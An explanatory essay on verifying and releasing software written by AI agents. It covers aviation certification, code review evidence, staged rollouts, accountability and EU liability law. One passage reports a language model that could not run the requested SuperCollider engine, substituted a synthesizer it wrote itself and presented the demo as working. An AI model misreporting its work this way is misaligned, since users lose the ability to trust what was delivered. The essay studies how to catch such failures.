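Reducing how much depends on a program is often easier than proving that the program is extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years. A shutdown program that failed once in 10,000 demands would fail to stop the reactor about once in 100,000 years. Designers who need better than that must add a separate safeguard. To support the software's once-in-10,000 figure, 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would be enough.

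The clinic can do something similar by having its database reject overlapping bookings, even if the booking program submits them. The clinic can also deny the program access to medical notes, prevent it from deleting old records, and keep backups where the program can't reach them. These limits still hold after the agent rewrites the program, as long as the agent can't change the limits themselves.

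A developer can also release a new version to a few users first. Suppose an online service handles a million requests a day, a new version fails on one request in 20, and a monitoring system takes ten minutes to detect the problem and restore the old version. About 350 requests would fail in that time if every user had the new version, but only three or four would fail if 1 percent of users had it.

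Releasing a new version to 1 percent of users first can miss rare faults. If the new version fails on one request in 100,000, those users together would see a failure about once every ten days. A developer who releases to everyone after a day would probably miss it, and an agent that delivers a new version daily leaves no time to wait longer. Automatically restoring the old version also can't undo the leak of a medical record, and it may not work if the new version has saved data in a form that the old one can't read.

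The clinic has too few patients to learn much from trying the new version on 1 percent of them. It could instead run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and compare their answers, while acting only on the old version's.

### How aviation certifies software

Aviation regulators have had to approve software that nobody could test for billions of hours. The main guidance is DO-178C. Engineers first assess what a failure would do to the aircraft, then give each piece of software a level from A to E, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

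At Level A, developers must write the tests from the requirements, trace every requirement to code and tests, and trace the code back to requirements. People other than the author must do much of the checking. The tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which means they show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The clinic's `can_book` function has three such conditions, one comparing rooms and two comparing times. One test must make all three true, and three more must each make a different one false. That adds two tests to the agent's original pair, and the new tests would catch two of the three planted faults that the pair missed. A test at the exact moment one booking ends would catch the third. DO-178C also calls for tests at such boundaries.

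DO-178C doesn't require a measured failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini quote a draft of the previous version, which said that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. They concluded that regulators wanted a very low failure rate but accepted weaker evidence because nobody could demonstrate such a rate. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

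The approach has worked well in practice. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been due to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This is true only if "failure" means that the software departed from its specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The code did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. The record also comes from experienced teams that change their software slowly, so it is weak evidence about an agent that lacks their experience and changes code quickly.

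### Aviation and code written by AI

Recent regulatory work on AI in aviation deals mostly with AI that assists crews or controls equipment, and much less with AI that writes ordinary software. In November 2025, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI. The rules leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

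The existing rules on tools therefore matter most. DO-178C treats a code generator as a tool that can introduce errors. As *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains, developers who want to rely on a tool's output without fully verifying it must first qualify the tool by showing that it works consistently and reliably for its purpose. EASA (2026) took the same position on AI tools in September. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output; otherwise, the strictness of the qualification should match the risk. EASA's statement doesn't mention code generation specifically, but it suggests a way to accept agent-written code without trusting the agent, which is to verify everything it delivers.

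Qualifying the agent itself looks much harder. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), from a workshop on open-source software in safety-critical systems, argues that AI output is too unpredictable for current qualification methods, and that a human must stay involved until the standard changes. That could take years, since EUROCAE's *WG-117* gives June 2029 as the target date for revised guidance on qualifying software tools. The unpredictability matters less if others verify the finished program, because its behavior no longer depends on the agent that wrote it.

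Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, say that accepting AI-written code with minimal review offers no path to certification under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Their system checks such code with formal methods and sends it back for revision, without requiring the developer to read the formal models. They describe the evidence it produces as a step towards certification. For now, an agent can reduce the work of writing aircraft software, but the software must still be verified.

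### Matching the evidence to the consequences

No standard sets thresholds for agent-written programs in general. The thresholds in the table are a judgement based on how much harm a failure could do and what evidence is achievable. The evidence in each row is needed in addition to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Worst likely result of a failure | Example | Evidence that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
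| A nuisance that the user would notice | A script that averages temperatures | A few examples with known answers |
| Lost time or money that people can recover | A program that books rooms | An approved specification, tests withheld from the agent, thousands of clean simulated days for each version, backups, and a trial alongside the old system |
| Harm that nobody can undo, with attackers choosing the inputs | Access to patients' records | Determined attacks by independent experts, proofs of the main access rules, strict limits on what the program can reach, and new checks after every change |
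| Injury, if a separate safeguard also fails | Software that triggers an emergency shutdown | About 30,000 clean, realistic demands on a version that then stays fixed, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the software, and an assurance case that outsiders have challenged |
| Many deaths, with no other safeguard | Flight control | Full independent verification to Level A, proofs where possible, and very slow change. Testing alone can't suffice, and neither can anything the agent reports about its own work |

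## Releasing code that no person has read

In human code review, someone other than the author reads a change before it joins the program. Review can find faults, keeps more than one person familiar with the program, and ends in an approval that makes someone answerable for the change. Agents write code faster than people can read it, and some developers no longer try to read it. Whether that is reckless depends on which of these three benefits require a person to look at the code.

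### Developers who have stopped reading

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code easy for people to read. In July 2026 he announced that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents" (quoted in Seemann 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). He said this was the only way to benefit from their productivity. He relied instead on "extreme constraints", including unit tests, test scenarios in near-plain English, quality measurements and mutation testing, and claimed very high confidence in code that passed them all.

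Martin partly retreated from those constraints in September, but did not move towards reading the code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a post in which Martin says the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness [the constraints] was obviated". If Martin still reads no code, his confidence now rests mainly on the agents themselves. Fowler also complains that Martin's posts gave few details, so outsiders can't judge how well either approach worked.

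The security company StrongDM forbids people to write or read its code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) states the rule on reading as "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write code and run it until it behaves as the scenarios describe.

Other developers have no such rule but rarely read the code. In *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (2026), Bouchery describes having an agent derive test cases from the specification before it writes any code. The agent then turns the cases into a script that runs without a language model, so the result can't be hallucinated. Bouchery still makes the agents keep the code readable in case someone has to read it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in open-source projects closed without explicit review.

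Addy Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, changed position during 2026. In January, Osmani advised developers to prove with tests and demonstrations that a change works, then use human review "for risk, intent, and accountability", and considered human oversight of security non-negotiable (*AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, 2026). By September, Osmani held that people needn't read all the code, as long as every change gets some review and a person is responsible for the decision to release it (*The Code Nobody Reads*, 2026).

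### Finding faults

LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones in which formal code inspections found 60 to 65 percent of hidden faults, while most forms of testing found about 30 percent. But a formal inspection is slow, and several people prepare for it. An everyday review is often one colleague looking over a pull request between other tasks, and it probably finds far fewer faults.

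Everyday reviewers also spend much of their effort on things other than finding defects. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft that classified 570 review comments and found that only 14 percent concerned defects. Most of the others shared knowledge, suggested better approaches or kept up the team's habits.

Automated reviewers can find some of the faults. Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Osmani points out that most of those bugs had already got past careful people. The estimate covers bugs that earlier checks had missed, so it can't be compared with the 60 percent figure for inspections. It also doesn't show how often an automated reviewer would miss faults that people catch.

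The best evidence that a product can do without routine code review comes from hardware and predates agents. *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* describes Luu's time at Centaur, a processor design company. In 2013, Centaur had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that generated and ran tests around the clock. Nobody reviewed code by default, although a designer could ask a colleague to look at something tricky. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu guesses that companies too nervous to give up review ship bugs at perhaps a thousand times that rate.

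Centaur had advantages that a clinic lacks. Half of these engineers specialised in testing, and a processor has a detailed definition of what each instruction should do, so a computer can check the results of random tests. If nobody has written down how the clinic's software should behave, someone who knows the clinic and reads the code might notice a cancellation rule that looks wrong but that no test would catch.

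That reader's knowledge may be more useful in writing the specification than in reading the code, though. In Anthropic's bug-finding experiment, Claude's code reviews found far more bugs when the model was told which rule the program broke. Finding bugs often requires a person to say what the code should do, even if no person reads it.

### What happened when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers and found that the company had roughly reached the target by April 2026. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had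 about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers reverted, or undid, a slightly smaller share of changes than before. That could mean the lost reading had been adding little, but revert rates are weak evidence of quality. A revert happens only if a change is faulty, somebody notices, and that person undoes it instead of repairing it. Let $f$ be the share of changes that are faulty, $d$ the share of those faults that developers detect, and $u$ the share of detected faults that they undo. Then

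$$\text{share reverted} = f \times d \times u$$

Suppose 6 percent of changes are faulty, and developers detect half of those and revert a third of the ones they detect, so they revert 1 percent of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 12 percent while detection falls to a quarter, they still revert 1 percent. At this company, the share of faulty changes detected ($d$) could have fallen because people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes, and the share of detected ones reverted ($u$) could have fallen because agents make repairs quick.

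He and colleagues also caution that the company may have used its "AI-written" label more often for safe changes, and that reverts don't capture incidents, undiscovered faults or damage to maintainability. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, which seems right.

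Much of the extra code that agents write never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tool was associated with about 17 times as many lines of code and 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases. Several app stores gained many new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

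Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For a single stage in which code $X$ and human effort $H$ count equally, that elasticity gives an output of

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

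If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, $Y$ is also 1, and making $X$ unlimited while $H$ stays at 1 raises $Y$ only to 1.26. The equal weights are just for illustration, and the estimates don't separate review from other human work. Some of the added code may not have been worth releasing.

In a November 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, VentureBeat). This is a weak check because an agent tends to repeat its own mistakes. But 82 percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, so in many organisations the agent's review must be in addition to human review.

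The benefit of that manual review is less clear. Fifty-eight percent of respondents understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11 percent mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review and benefits if companies think their reviewers can't cope. However, the records from He and colleagues suggest the same problem, and they didn't come from anyone selling a review tool.

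### Two failures and the checks that would have caught them

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that they could read and change the site's data. The site's public code contained a database key. This is normal for the database service it used, provided the developer also sets rules limiting what the key gives access to, but those rules were missing. Wiz reported that the database exposed about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.

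A person reading the program line by line could have overlooked this fault because it was a missing setting. An automated attack like those *BaxBench* runs would have caught it by using the public key to request another user's records. A reviewer with a short checklist to go through before opening any site to the public would also have caught it.

Sam Aaron, who develops music software, told LeadDev about catching a different kind of failure before release. Aaron had asked a language model to make SuperCollider, a 30-year-old sound engine, run in a web browser. Half an hour later the model had produced a working demo, but the sound came from a synthesizer the model had written itself because it hadn't managed to run SuperCollider.

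A test that checked whether the demo made a sound would have passed. Differential testing would have exposed the substitution by playing the same complicated piece through the demo and the original engine. A brief look at the code would also have exposed it, because a reader can see that the requested engine is missing without following every line. A short reading can therefore reveal that an agent has built the wrong thing, though it can't confirm that a program works.

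### Keeping someone who understands the program

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other programs, requires a person to review every change as part of its compliance rules. When LeadDev spoke to Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, the company's pull requests had doubled in a year while its number of engineers had grown by about 40 percent. Fong-Jones worried about code reaching users when neither its author nor its reviewer understands it. In January, Osmani asked how an engineer can repair a program at two in the morning if the person who submitted the code can't explain it.

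One of the two main answers from developers who no longer read the code is that an up-to-date specification can hold the knowledge of how the program works. Bouchery argues that an agent without a specification has to work out the program from its code, and may change one part without noticing that another depends on it. A specification helps the next agent, but Naur would object that it may not record why each rule is there.

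The other answer is that an agent can explain code on demand. The October instalment of Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) discusses Geoffrey Huntley, who no longer thinks code should be readable by humans. In Huntley's example, a model explains a Haskell function by translating it into Python. Fowler takes this to mean that code still has a role in explanation, although the version people read needn't be the version the computer stores. But a person who reads only the translation depends on it being accurate.

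The programming language also affects how much code there is to read. Fowler cites an experiment by Sam Ruby in which a web application took about 60,000 tokens in Ruby and 4 million after translation into C. An owner who wants people to understand the program therefore has a reason to have agents write it in a compact language.

An organisation can test whether people understand a program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. The team must show a thorough understanding of the design and of how the code behaves, though no single member has to know everything. If the team fails, work on that piece and any release that depends on it stop until the team has fixed the problem.

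The proposal is meant for companies developing the most advanced AI, but a smaller version would suit other software. Before the clinic accepts its booking program, the person who will look after it could explain what happens when two receptionists save clashing bookings at once, and how to restore yesterday's schedule. That person could learn the answers by reading the code, questioning an agent or experimenting with the program. Somebody has to make the effort to learn them, even if nobody reads the code. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who didn't.

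### Who answers for a failure

Seemann accepts that reading code never caught every fault, and sees no inherent barrier to having language models write and check software entirely by themselves. On this view, people's knowledge of a program comes from predictions that a test could prove wrong. Seemann considers blame a harder problem, and imagines a trial in which the judge tells a developer, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." Such a case could arise even if the process produced fewer faults than any human team, because it would still sometimes do serious damage.

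In its survey, LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent the person who approved it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior", and that existing regulatory frameworks aren't ready for it.

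The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product and covers some kinds of harm caused by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Liability doesn't depend on whether anyone read the code, so human review is no defence in itself, and neither is the fact that an agent wrote the program.

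The directive places liability first on the manufacturer. This includes a business that has a product made and sells it under its own name, or that develops one for its own use. A clinic that has an agent build its booking program could therefore be the manufacturer. A patient might also be able to sue the agent's developer, though this is less certain. The agent is a product too, but the patient would have to show that the agent itself was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

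Several provisions matter for programs that agents keep changing:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, within the manufacturer's control.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
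- Unless a member state has removed this defence, a manufacturer can argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That becomes harder to argue as models get better at finding bugs, even for a company that never used one to look.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a business that loses money through a faulty program usually has to rely on its contract. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

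A leak of patients' records doesn't trigger the directive on its own either. It falls under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation from the organisation that controlled their data if that organisation broke the regulation's rules. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

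A person can be answerable for code without reading it, and being answerable gives them a reason to make sure the checks are good. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation.

### Whether a person has to stay in the loop

People often say that a human must stay in the loop when agents write software. As an argument for having a person read every change before release, it needs four premises:

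1. Programs that agents write contain faults that automated checks miss.
2. A person who reads the code will find many of those faults.
3. People can read carefully at the rate that agents write.
4. No better use of the same person's time is available.

The first premise is true at present. Even Claude Mythos 5.2 missed some of the known bugs in Anthropic's experiment. A proof can replace reading the code for the behaviour it covers, but most programs don't have one.

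Human code review is much more reliable when reviewers are prepared and unhurried than when they are tired. Fong-Jones told LeadDev that anyone who reviews code all day "will become tired and start stamping everything". Reviewers also need to understand the code, so a clinic manager who can't program adds nothing by approving a pull request.

The third fails for large programs because a person can't read the code fast enough. Suppose a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour. Factory's agents wrote a 115,000-line copy of GDAL in 197 hours, or about 584 lines an hour, so even a reader working nonstop would have fallen behind. Reading the finished copy would take about 383 hours, or nearly ten 40-hour weeks.

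Reviewers seem to read less closely as the amount of code grows. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line, and far fewer still on code from automated accounts. Each AI-written change may also need more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. In contrast, He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, although the reviews there took about 20 percent longer.

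By contrast, a small program such as a 3,000-line booking system would take ten hours to read. That is a small burden compared with a leak of patients' records, so a clinic that can find a competent reader has no good reason to leave a program of that size unread.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Ten hours would also be enough to correct the specification, work out which permission tests are missing, or try to break into the program, and each of these can expose faults that a line-by-line reading would not. A person's time is also more useful on the parts where a mistake would do the most harm. Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, says that most of the company's low-impact changes ship without human review. Gill would send changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer responsible for that area, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

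Osmani bases the choice on how hard it is to check work nobody has read and how hard it is to undo a failure the checks miss. A badly placed button is easy to fix, and releasing a change to a few users first can limit some other failures, but a leaked medical record can't be undone. So for the clinic, it is worth having a programmer spend a morning on the few hundred lines that contain the rules on who may see which record, the overlap check, and any code that deletes or converts stored data, even if nobody reads the rest.
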